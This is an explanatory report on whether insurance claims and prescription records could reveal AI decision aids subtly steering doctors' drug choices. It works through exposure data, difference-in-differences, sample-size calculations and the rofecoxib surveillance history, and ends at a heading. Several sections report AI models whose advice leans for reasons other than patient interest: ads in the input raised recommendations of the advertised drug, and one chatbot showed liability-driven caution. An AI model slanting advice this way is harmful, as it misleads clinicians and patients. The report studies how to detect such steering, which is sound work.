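# Can administrative data detect subtle steering by AI decision aids?

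## What steering would look like in administrative records

Insurers, pharmacies and hospitals keep a record of nearly every prescription, and many doctors now ask an AI system for advice before prescribing. If that advice slightly favoured one drug, the effect might show up in the records. Suppose three drugs suit patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure about equally well, and doctors at one hospital prescribe each drug to a third of these patients. The hospital then gives the doctors an AI aid that lists all three drugs but puts drug A first a little more often than the others, and drug A's share rises from 33% to 35%. Every patient still gets an acceptable drug, so a reviewer would find no mistake in any single prescription and could see the change only in the total.

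An advisory AI recommends an option, and a person makes the decision. Steering means that the AI's recommendations systematically favour one option for reasons other than the interest of the user or the patient. Money can cause steering, as when the health-record company Practice Fusion took an opioid maker's payment for an alert to doctors. Advertisements can also cause it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test in which an advertisement raised the share of AI answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

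An AI decision aid can steer people without anyone intending it to. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied the logs of a chatbot that patients of a large Chinese hospital could consult before their appointments. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, yet it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the developers' fear of liability, because a harmful drug recommendation can lead to a lawsuit, whereas the patient and the health system bear the cost of a needless test. They do not say whether patients were better or worse off, since doctors at such hospitals may well overprescribe. Whether advice counts as steering depends on why it favors one option, so steering can benefit patients by accident.

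An ordinary error differs from steering because the recommendation is wrong on its merits, and a pharmacist can catch it by checking that one answer. Steering can consist entirely of defensible answers. A mistake that a model repeats thousands of times in the same direction is a borderline case, since it shifts decisions much as a paid preference would. Drift is a change in a model's behaviour over time, for instance after an update. It may go in any direction, while a steered model may have favoured the same options since its first day, leaving no change to notice.

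Legitimate guidance is the hardest thing to tell apart from steering. If a new trial finds that drug A prevents more strokes, or its price halves, a good aid should recommend it more often, and prescriptions will change just as they would under steering. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that AI models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians chose. This difference could reflect steering or legitimate guidance, depending on what the extra tests do for patients, and a comparison of costs cannot settle that.

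### What the records contain and omit

Administrative data, such as insurance claims, dispensed prescriptions and voter rolls, are records that an organisation makes to run a service rather than for research. A US insurance claim is in effect an itemised bill that identifies the patient and the clinician and gives the date, a diagnosis code, a code for each service and the amount charged. It leaves out most test results, how ill the patient was beyond what the diagnosis code implies, and the alternatives the doctor considered.

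A pharmacy's dispensing record gives the drug, strength, quantity, date and usually the prescriber. It often has no diagnosis, so an analyst cannot always tell whether a patient who received drug A could equally well have taken drug B or C. If the patient never collects the medicine, there is no dispensing record. The electronic health record is closest to the decision. It contains the doctor's notes, laboratory results and orders, and an audit log that timestamps each user action. But *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that the audit log does not capture the use of AI models. Medicine also has no widely adopted standard for recording who consulted a model, when, and about which patient.

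Some uses of AI do appear in billing records. By 2023, the American Medical Association's billing codes for US clinicians included 32 codes covering 16 procedures that rely on AI devices. Clinicians rarely used these codes between January 2015 and June 2023, according to a national database of 16 billion claims, most of them from commercial health plans. Software that assesses coronary artery disease, for example by building a three-dimensional model of the arteries from a scan, accounted for 67,306 claims. Systems that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina accounted for 15,097. No other AI procedure reached 10,000 claims, only four of the 16 had more than 1,000, and two had none.

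These are devices that perform a billable procedure on a scan or an image. Asking a chatbot a question is not a billable procedure, so a doctor who does so generates no code and no claim. Codes are imperfect even for devices, because some glucose monitors with AI share a billing code with monitors that have none. For the great majority of claims, an analyst can therefore see which drug the patient received but not whether an AI system had any part in the choice.

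### Who has consulted an AI system

The missing item is exposure, meaning a decision-maker's contact with the AI system or other software under study. Such contact is now common. On October 15, 2026, the medical journal JAMA published the first large study of how US clinicians use OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers medical questions from the research literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent it 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period.

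Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 556,200 of the users were physicians and that a third of the physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, where steering could change prescriptions. Questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% of the total in some specialties to 88% in others. A cardiologist who asks about a skin condition would have trouble noticing that the answer is slanted. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers, at about two and a half times their share of the workforce.

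Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, which describes how the service is used. It has no data on whether the answers were right, whether they changed anyone's care, or what happened to patients. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found only 11 evaluations of the service, most of them narrow. In those evaluations, the service often reinforced a clinical decision and seldom changed it. If that holds in practice, any slant in the answers would be weaker in prescriptions.

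OpenEvidence's logs could in principle supply the exposure data that insurance claims lack. The company requires doctors to sign up with their National Provider Identifier, the number the US government issues to each licensed provider, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice*, which relays reporting by NBC News. Insurance claims identify clinicians by the same number. An analyst with both the logs and the claims could match each user to their claims and compare what they prescribed before and after they first used the service. The comparison is worth making because advertising by drug and device companies pays for the service.

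As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have linked these data. Anupam Jena, a Harvard professor and the JAMA study's corresponding author, told his university that information on how doctors' use of AI affects patients is still limited. The company or a partner could have linked the data privately without leaving any public trace.

Linking records of exposure to claims data is an established technique. *The Detailing Margin* (Staiger, Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) linked newly available records of sales visits by the opioid maker Purdue Pharma to the Medicare claims of Massachusetts physicians from 2006 to 2018. High exposure to the visits raised prescriptions of Purdue's opioids by 11%. Advertisers routinely make similar links. Digiday describes how Doceree, which places advertisements in front of doctors, works with suppliers of claims and pharmacy data to measure "script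 lift", the number of new prescriptions that follow a campaign. People who sell influence over prescribing evidently think that claims can reveal it if they know which doctors saw the message.

A join on the provider number would still show only that a doctor used OpenEvidence in March, not which of that month's patients the questions were about. Some hospitals make a finer match harder. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence* instructs staff to keep protected health information (PHI) out of their queries. Matching may become easier as the service moves inside hospital software. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reported that every US hospital can now integrate the platform into its electronic health record system for free. Integration would at least give each hospital a start date, and it could let the hospital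 connect a question to a patient.

Noori and colleagues propose to record exposure directly. Under their protocol, MedLog, each use of a medical AI model creates an entry with nine fields, including the model and its version, the user (by provider number where possible), the patient, the output and, when someone can supply it, the outcome. The version field would help to separate drift from a constant lean. They tried the protocol at four sites in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. The largest, in New York, produced 2.9 million entries on 791,319 patients. The outcome field is the weakest because action may follow advice after a delay, the relevant data may be in another system, and it's harder to tell whose decision the advice influenced in a hospital ward, where a team shares the decisions, than in an outpatient clinic.

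Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that epidemiologists have established ways to measure exposure to air pollution or tobacco but not to AI. They borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's own chosen use of an AI tool. Ambient exposure reaches people through the institutions and professionals they deal with, whether or not they use AI themselves. A doctor who consults OpenEvidence has personal exposure, and the doctor's patients have ambient exposure. A survey that asks patients about their own AI use would class those who have never used it as unexposed.

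Parikh and colleagues give several reasons why the measurement is hard. Company logs cover only users, so studying AI through them is like studying smoking with data on cigarette buyers alone. The representative surveys that do include non-users aren't linked to health outcomes. The exposure also changes while researchers study it, because developers update their models and chatbots adapt their answers to the person asking. And one person's use can affect another's decisions, as when a doctor picks up a habit from a colleague who uses the aid, which makes it hard to separate exposed from unexposed people. Drug companies must report on the safety of their products, whereas AI companies can keep the data on theirs private, so Parikh and colleagues call for mandatory data-sharing and registries of AI exposure.

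### Three comparisons

With or without good exposure data, an investigator needs something to compare prescriptions with. The simplest comparison is between one prescriber and their peers. If a doctor gives drug A to 60% of suitable patients and similar doctors nearby give it to 33%, the doctor stands out. This works for an individual who behaves very differently from everyone else, but it works badly for an AI aid, which may shift a whole profession by two percentage points, because the doctor's peers shift too.

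Comparing one period with another avoids that problem, because it can detect a shift that all doctors share. AJMC's *Prescriptions of Ivermectin for Cancer Doubled After Celebrity Podcast Endorsement* (2026) describes a study that used health records from several centres to count same-day prescriptions of ivermectin and a benzimidazole, two kinds of antiparasitic drug. Between January and July 2025, after a celebrity had endorsed the combination on a podcast, doctors prescribed it 1.97 times as often as in the same months of 2024, and 2.63 times as often to patients with cancer. A doubling in prescriptions of such an unusual combination is easy to detect, and the podcast is a plausible cause. A rise in a common drug's share from 33% to 35% would be harder to attribute to an AI aid, because new guidelines, price changes, shortages and new competitors all move shares by that much, and any of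 them could coincide with the aid's launch.

The third comparison sets exposed doctors against unexposed doctors over time. Its usual form is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in the unexposed group:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

If drug A's share rises from 34% to 38% among doctors who start using the aid and from 32% to 34% among doctors who don't, the estimated effect of the aid is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that raised the share equally in both groups, such as a price cut. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the aid their shares would have changed by the same amount. Analysts usually check whether the shares moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable,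 though not proven.

Chen and colleagues made a stronger version of this comparison in the Chinese hospital trial by randomly assigning access to the chatbot. Using the hospital's administrative records from a month and more than 10,000 outpatient visits, they compared patients with and without access who saw the same physician. Access lowered the chance of receiving any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Both changes matched the lean they had found in the chatbot's advice.

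Two details of the trial suggest that such a lean could be hard to detect in routine records. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that prescribing fell by 27 points among those who did, so the average effect across all patients with access was only about a sixth as large (0.17 × 27 ≈ 4.6 points). Total spending also did not change, because savings on drugs offset the cost of the extra tests, so an insurer who tracked only total spending would have missed the effect.

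When most doctors use the same aid, those who do not are likely to be unusual in other ways, yet the difference-in-differences estimate uses them as the comparison group.

### Signals, false alarms and confounding

Any of these comparisons can produce a signal, a departure from expectation large enough to investigate. A signal doesn't prove a cause, because chance alone produces some. For example, a doctor might treat 150 suitable patients a year and, without steering, give drug A to a third of them on average. The expected number is 50, but the actual number will commonly differ by about six because of chance in the mix of patients. If an investigator flags every doctor who reaches 60, about 5% of unsteered doctors will be flagged in a given year. Among 10,000 unsteered doctors, that would be about 500 false alarms.

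If an AI aid raises the doctor's rate to 35%, the expected number becomes 52 or 53, and the chance of reaching 60 is still only about 12%. That chance is the test's statistical power, the probability of finding an effect of a given size when the effect is real. The investigator would miss the steering in roughly seven out of eight doctors steered this much. A lower threshold would catch more of them but produce more false alarms. Pooling the records of many doctors works better, because random variation largely cancels out while a shift shared by all the doctors remains.

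Pooling makes estimates more precise but does not remove confounding, which is a difference between exposed and unexposed groups that mimics or hides an effect of the exposure. The young doctors who use OpenEvidence most may also adopt new drugs sooner than their older colleagues. If they do, and drug A is new, its share will rise faster among users even if the aid's advice is neutral. Location can also confound the comparison. In the claims for AI devices, 32% of the zip codes where clinicians used them had a median household income above $100,000, against 17% of the zip codes in a random sample of other claims. Patients in richer areas may have insurance that covers newer and more expensive drugs, and an analyst who overlooks this could wrongly attribute the resulting prescriptions to the software.

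## An advertising test of AI models and the number of records needed

How many records an investigator must pool depends on how much the AI changes prescribing. Researchers have measured the first step, the change in the AI's advice. Mahmud Omar, a physician-scientist at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, and his colleagues ran the advertising test mentioned earlier and published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026.

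Omar's team gave 33 physician-written clinical cases to 12 AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Shryock, the models received each case either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient and the treatment options stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the answers must have come from the advertisement. The team analysed 258,559 responses. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, adds that the models were the February 2026 versions and that in the main experiment they had to choose one of four drugs. The advertisement described its product but did not ask the model to recommend it.

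The advertised drug's share of responses rose 12.6 percentage points, from 35% to 47.6%. (Jeannot gives 12.7, probably because of rounding.) The rise varied widely between developers. It exceeded 20 points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no net effect. In four combinations of drug and model, two of them involving the heart failure drug dapagliflozin, the share went from 0% to 100%. The size of any effect on prescriptions would therefore depend heavily on which model a doctor's software uses.

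The advertisements mostly shifted recommendations among drugs that were all clinically appropriate. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. In a subset of free-text answers, 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the models' stated confidence did not change. Jeannot reports that answers choosing the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. An auditor with access to a company's logs could look for that overlap, but prescription records do not contain the answers' wording.

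The experiment has limits that matter for estimating real effects. Omar and colleagues put a single advertisement directly into the model's input and asked one question per conversation. Advertisements shown on the screen but kept out of the model's input would not produce this tilt, although doctors would still see them. The team did not test specialised medical tools such as OpenEvidence or examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health.

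The 12.6-point change is also measured from a starting point that may itself be slanted. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's announcement *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026) describes about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models, with no advertisement involved. Several products were available for each pairing of a disease and an active ingredient, yet on average the models' first choice was the same product in 97.5% of cases. The models tended to prefer brand-name products to generics. Much of this preference might not appear in dispensing records, because US pharmacists commonly supply the generic when a doctor prescribes the brand name.

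Advice also varies with how a user asks for it. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put the same 19 mental health cases to 41 models in the words of a clinician, a relative and a patient, and collected 35,055 answers. Many models gave clinicians something like a specialist's consultation and gave lay people simpler, more hedged advice. Only five of the 41 models offered a dated version that the researchers could hold fixed, so a tilt measured in February with one style of question may have grown, shrunk or disappeared by summer.

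### From advice to prescriptions

A change in advice affects a prescription only if a doctor asks the AI and then acts on the answer. As a first approximation:

shift in prescriptions = shift in advice × share of decisions in which the doctor consults the AI × share of changed advice that the doctor follows

The last factor is the increase in the chance that a doctor prescribes drug A when the AI recommends A instead of something else. A doctor who would have prescribed A anyway adds nothing to this increase, even though the decision agrees with the advice.

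Suppose that an aid has the average tilt that Omar and colleagues found, that doctors consult it for 20% of the relevant decisions, and that they follow 10% of the changed advice. The last two figures are assumptions. Then:

12.6 points × 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.25 points

Drug A's share would rise from 35% to about 35.25%, or one extra prescription for Drug A in every 400. In the earlier hospital example, the share rose by two points, which is eight times as much.

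Multiplying the three factors assumes they are unrelated, which is probably too simple. Doctors are likely to consult the AI when they are unsure, and unsure doctors are easier to sway. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians relied on the AI most for hospital and specialist cases outside their usual scope. If the steering mostly affects such cases, the true shift will be larger than the formula predicts.

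The share of consultations in which clinicians use AI can also be well above 20%. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 16 primary care clinics in Kenya whose record system had a button for requesting advice from GPT-4o. Clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. At one clinic, the figure had reached 80.6% by September.

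### How often doctors follow the advice

Experiments with written cases are the best evidence on the last factor, since researchers can compare what doctors choose with and without the AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to decide how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in up to six difficult cases each of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the AI recommended a single treatment, the share of physicians choosing it rose from 8.0% to 26.8%. That gives a follow rate of about 19%, nearly twice the rate assumed above.

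The rise did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. But the physicians' decisions were optimal 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation exactly, because many responded to a weak recommendation by choosing a neighbouring treatment. This protects patients, but it would complicate a search of the records. If a doctor responded to a recommendation for drug A by prescribing a closely related drug, an analyst who counted only drug A would miss that part of the effect.

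Another group of physicians in the same experiment saw a list of treatments to avoid. With a poor-quality list, the share of physicians who chose a treatment on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. An aid can therefore shift prescriptions toward a drug by warning against its competitors as well as by recommending it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The cases closest to steering are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases (35%).

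When physicians judged that at least one citation supported the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they found no such support. These numbers are small, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to see good or bad citations. The pattern is still worrying for choices between equally suitable drugs, because a steered aid could cite sound research in favour of whichever drug it named.

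In other experiments, doctors also changed their decisions after seeing AI advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, and the physicians' accuracy rose by about 18 points after they saw GPT-4's advice. This was a single case, and only 12% had at first answered the triage question correctly, which left a lot of room for improvement. In *Scalable Evaluation*, reviewing an AI's recommendations raised physicians' adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0%. A rise in accuracy is an imperfect measure of the follow rate, though, because it depends on the quality of the advice as well as physicians' willingness to take it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave clinicians systematically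 biased recommendations. These lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

In all of these experiments, doctors saw the advice when they had little else to do. Evidence from working clinics is more mixed. For Agweyu and colleagues, physicians reviewed 1,469 of the Kenyan records and judged that the AI had led to no change in 62%, a minor change in 24% and a major change in 13%. But of 115 harmful recommendations, the clinicians appeared to have adopted 22% fully and another 37% in part. The reviewers inferred this from the notes, so some clinicians might have made the same decision without the AI.

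*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helped patients prepare for consultations. The researchers did little better than chance at identifying from physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. They also found no significant difference in test ordering or treatment plans. However, the trial could have missed a small effect, and PreA was not designed to recommend drugs to doctors.

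Based on these results, the follow rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about a third, or higher when the citations look convincing. Ten percent is a cautious estimate for a busy clinic. None of the experiments measured the case that matters most here, a switch between two drugs that suit the patient equally well. Doctors have less reason to resist such a switch than an error, but habit makes it easy to keep prescribing a familiar drug that works.

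### The basic calculation

Finding a difference of 0.25 points means separating it from chance. If each of two groups contains n prescriptions and the true share of drug A is p, the difference between the two observed shares will vary by chance with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The test needs the real difference, d, to be large compared with this. Setting d equal to (z_alpha + z_beta) standard errors and solving for n gives the usual formula:

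n per group = 2p(1 − p)(z_alpha + z_beta)² / d²

Here z_alpha sets the rate of false alarms and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The other constant, z_beta, sets the statistical power and is 0.84 for an 80% chance of finding the effect. With p = 0.35 and d = 0.00252:

n = 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.00252² ≈ 560,000

The investigator needs about 560,000 prescriptions from doctors with access to the aid and as many from doctors without it.

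The size of the effect matters most in the formula because it is squared in the denominator, so halving it quadruples the number of records needed. Any link in the chain that weakens the effect can therefore greatly increase that number. The tilt in the AI's answers is 12.6 points, which the same formula shows can be detected with only about 225 responses per group. The tilt in prescriptions is a fiftieth as large, so detecting it takes 2,500 times as many observations. Omar and colleagues collected far more than 225 responses because they wanted results for many models and drugs, and because repeated answers to one case resemble each other.

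Testing the model directly therefore takes much less data than searching for its effects in administrative records, provided the tester can reproduce what doctors see. An outsider who questions a public chatbot might not get the same advertisements, instructions or software version as a hospital's doctors.

Logs showing exactly which decisions involved the AI would also reduce the number of records needed, because the investigator could leave out the 80% of decisions that did not. The shift among the remaining decisions would be 1.26 points, and detecting it would take about 22,500 prescriptions per group, one twenty-fifth of the original number. The investigator would still need a fair comparison, since doctors may consult the AI more often about unusual patients.

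Less cautious assumptions also reduce the number of prescriptions needed. With the consultation rate from the Kenyan clinics (46.8%) and the follow rate from the sepsis experiment (18.8%), the overall shift would be 1.1 points, and about 29,000 prescriptions per group would be enough. If an aid never recommended a drug before the advertisement and always recommended it afterwards, even the cautious rates of 20% and 10% would produce a shift of two points. Detecting that shift would take roughly 9,000 prescriptions per group if the drug's share of actual prescriptions starts at 35%.

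### Clustering by prescriber

The formula treats every prescription as a separate piece of evidence, but a doctor who likes drug A prescribes it again and again. A hundred prescriptions from one doctor therefore reveal less about doctors in general than a hundred prescriptions from a hundred doctors. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between doctors. If each doctor contributes m prescriptions and the correlation is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of:

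1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 prescriptions per doctor and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Each group then needs about 3.3 million prescriptions instead of 560,000, written by some 33,000 doctors.

Collecting more records per doctor hardly reduces the number of doctors needed. If each doctor contributed 1,000 prescriptions instead of 100, the investigator would still need about 29,000 doctors per group, and nearly nine times as many prescriptions in total. With these inputs, the study would need at least 28,000 doctors per group however many prescriptions each contributed. A large claims database can therefore be less informative than one would expect from its number of rows.

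Clinical trials of AI aids have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that randomised clinicians, not patients, to work with or without AI assistance. It enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinicians, about 94 patients each. Treatment failed in 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had the AI and in 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the result was compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. A trial of this size can rule out a very large harm, but it was too small to detect a shift of a quarter of a percentage point in the choice of drug.

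An investigator can reduce the clustering penalty by comparing each doctor's decisions before and after they began using the aid. Stable preferences then cancel out, and only changes in the doctor's habits remain as noise. This requires records from the earlier period and a reasonably exact start date.

### Scanning many drugs and tools

So far the investigator has known which drug and which aid to examine. Someone without a suspicion would have to test many combinations, perhaps 500 drugs and 20 aids, or 10,000 tests in all. At the 5% level, that would produce about 500 false alarms, as in the earlier example of 10,000 unsteered doctors.

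The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each combination falls to 0.0005%, and z_alpha rises from 1.96 to about 4.56. The required number of prescriptions grows by a factor of (4.56 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 3.7. With clustering also included, each group needs about 12.5 million prescriptions.

Running 10,000 times as many tests requires only 3.7 times as many records for each test. The main difficulty is that each combination needs its own 12.5 million relevant prescriptions in each group, which a rarely used drug will never have. The investigator can avoid needing the extra records by first questioning the AI tools directly, or by finding out who pays for their advertising, and then testing only the combinations that look suspicious.

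### Wrong labels of exposure

Claims do not record who consulted an AI, so an investigator might have to guess from a doctor's age or from whether the doctor's hospital has bought the software. If the guesses are right for 70% of each group, then 30% of the doctors labelled as exposed never had the aid, and 30% of those labelled as unexposed did.

Drug A's share rises by 0.7d in the first group and by 0.3d in the second, so the visible difference is only 0.4d. In the example, it shrinks from 0.25 points to 0.1. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, it grows by a factor of 1/0.4² = 6.25. If the labels were right for 90% of each group, n would grow by a factor of only about 1.6. If they were no better than a coin toss, there would be no difference to detect. This calculation also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to prescribing habits. If they are related,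 the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

| Situation | Multiplies the number by | Prescriptions needed per group |
|---|---:|---:|
| One drug, one aid, perfect labels | – | 560,000 |
| Adding clustering by prescriber | 5.95 | 3.3 million |
| Adding a scan of 10,000 combinations | 3.7 | 12.5 million |
| Adding labels that are right for 70% | 6.25 | 78 million |

### Comparison with national datasets

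With all three complications, the two groups together need about 156 million prescriptions. National datasets are larger. Pharmacies in England dispense more than a billion items a year, and the US database used to count claims for AI devices held 16 billion claims covering eight and a half years.

Most of those records are irrelevant, however, because they concern other conditions or are repeat prescriptions for which nobody reconsidered the choice of drug. Suppose 5 million people in a country receive a first prescription for high blood pressure each year. The simplest test, with 1.1 million prescriptions in total, would need less than three months of data. Clustering would extend that to about 16 months, and all three complications together would extend it to 31 years. By then, the aid, the drugs and the guidelines would have changed many times.

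The study would run out of doctors even sooner. If each doctor wrote 100 prescriptions, 156 million prescriptions would require nearly 1.6 million doctors, but only 950,000 US clinicians had used OpenEvidence by June 2026. Collecting data for longer would not solve this, because the study would need about 1.3 million doctors even with unlimited prescriptions from each. Only a different comparison, such as comparing each doctor's prescriptions with their own earlier ones, could reduce the number of doctors needed.

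With the higher rates of consultation and compliance from the Kenyan clinics and the sepsis experiment, and the same three complications, the test would need about 8 million prescriptions in total, or roughly 19 months of data. Whether national records are large enough therefore depends mainly on how often doctors consult an AI before choosing a drug and how often its answer changes their choice. Researchers have barely measured either behaviour outside experiments. When the visible difference is only a tenth of a percentage point, a systematic error of that size could still hide or imitate it, however many records there are.

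## Rofecoxib and the speed of drug-safety surveillance

A database large enough to reveal an effect is of limited use if it does so years late. Drug regulators have long searched health records for effects that no single doctor can see, and the painkiller rofecoxib is their best-known failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999, and Merck sold it as Vioxx, mainly for arthritis. Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 million people had taken it by then.

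### How the heart risk emerged

Rofecoxib's trials before approval covered about 5,000 patients, and 11 of the 15 lasted less than six months (Wahab, Pratt and colleagues, *Comparing Time to Adverse Drug Reaction Signals*, 2013). Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in 2004 that the safety data at approval had shown no increased risk of heart attack or stroke. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug-safety office, disagreed, citing an earlier Merck trial that had found nearly seven times the usual heart attack risk at a low dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

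In June 2000, Merck gave the FDA the results of VIGOR, a trial in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.5% of the patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. VIGOR had no placebo group, because that would have meant leaving patients in pain. The difference could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen inhibits clotting, much as aspirin does, but to explain the whole difference it would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents.

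The FDA added the findings to the drug's label in April 2002, 22 months after receiving them. Graham testified that the label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

By then, Graham was studying the records of Kaiser Permanente, a California health insurer that also runs hospitals. KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks* reports that the study covered 1.39 million members, of whom 26,748 took rofecoxib. Compared with patients on a similar drug, celecoxib, those on high doses of rofecoxib had 3.7 times the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on low doses had 1.5 times. The study took nearly three years, and Graham presented it in August 2004, about five weeks before the withdrawal. He said his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Kweder said that FDA scientists had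 questioned the study's design, and that it is difficult in such studies to account for smoking, aspirin use and other influences on heart disease.

The evidence that ended sales came from another trial, APPROVe, in which Merck tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.92 times the placebo group's risk of heart attacks, strokes and related events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), and the difference appeared after 18 months of treatment. Graham applied the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe to American use of the drug and estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death. His own study of insurers' records gave a lower estimate of nearly 28,000.

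### Spontaneous reports

Regulators also collect spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers describe suspected side effects. The reports don't include the number of people who took a drug without trouble, so analysts cannot calculate a risk from them. Analysts instead use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a side effect makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

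The first row of the table below contains the Australian reports on rofecoxib up to the end of 2003, from Wahab and colleagues. The second row contains illustrative round numbers, chosen to give roughly the result they published.

| | Heart attack | Any other side effect | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rofecoxib | 15 | 635 | 650 |
| All other drugs | 440 | 99,560 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share in the first row by the share in the second:

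PRR = (15 / 650) / (440 / 100,000) = 2.31% / 0.44% ≈ 5.2

Heart attacks made up about five times as large a share of the reports on rofecoxib as of the reports on other drugs. This ratio is called the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Australian and British regulators treat a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance.

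By the end of 2001, Australia had received three reports of heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) was 2.11, but the chi-squared statistic was only 0.78. A year later there were six reports, the PRR was 2.70 and the chi-squared statistic was 4.56, which was enough for a signal. The regulator could thus have detected the signal from six reports, 21 months before the drug's withdrawal. Its advisory committee issued its first warning in October 2003.

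The PRR depends on people's willingness to report as well as on the drug. It jumped to 14.0 by the end of 2004, the year of the withdrawal, although the tablets had not become more dangerous. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found the same pattern in the World Health Organization's international database, where the signal appeared only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Of 2,422 heart attack reports, 93% concerned events that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it. The study's search may make the database look slower than it was, because it covered "acute myocardial infarction" and two rarer terms but not plain "myocardial infarction", which the Australian analysis included.

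Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so when a patient has one, the doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Spontaneous reporting works better for injuries that are rare without the drug.

### What health records could have revealed

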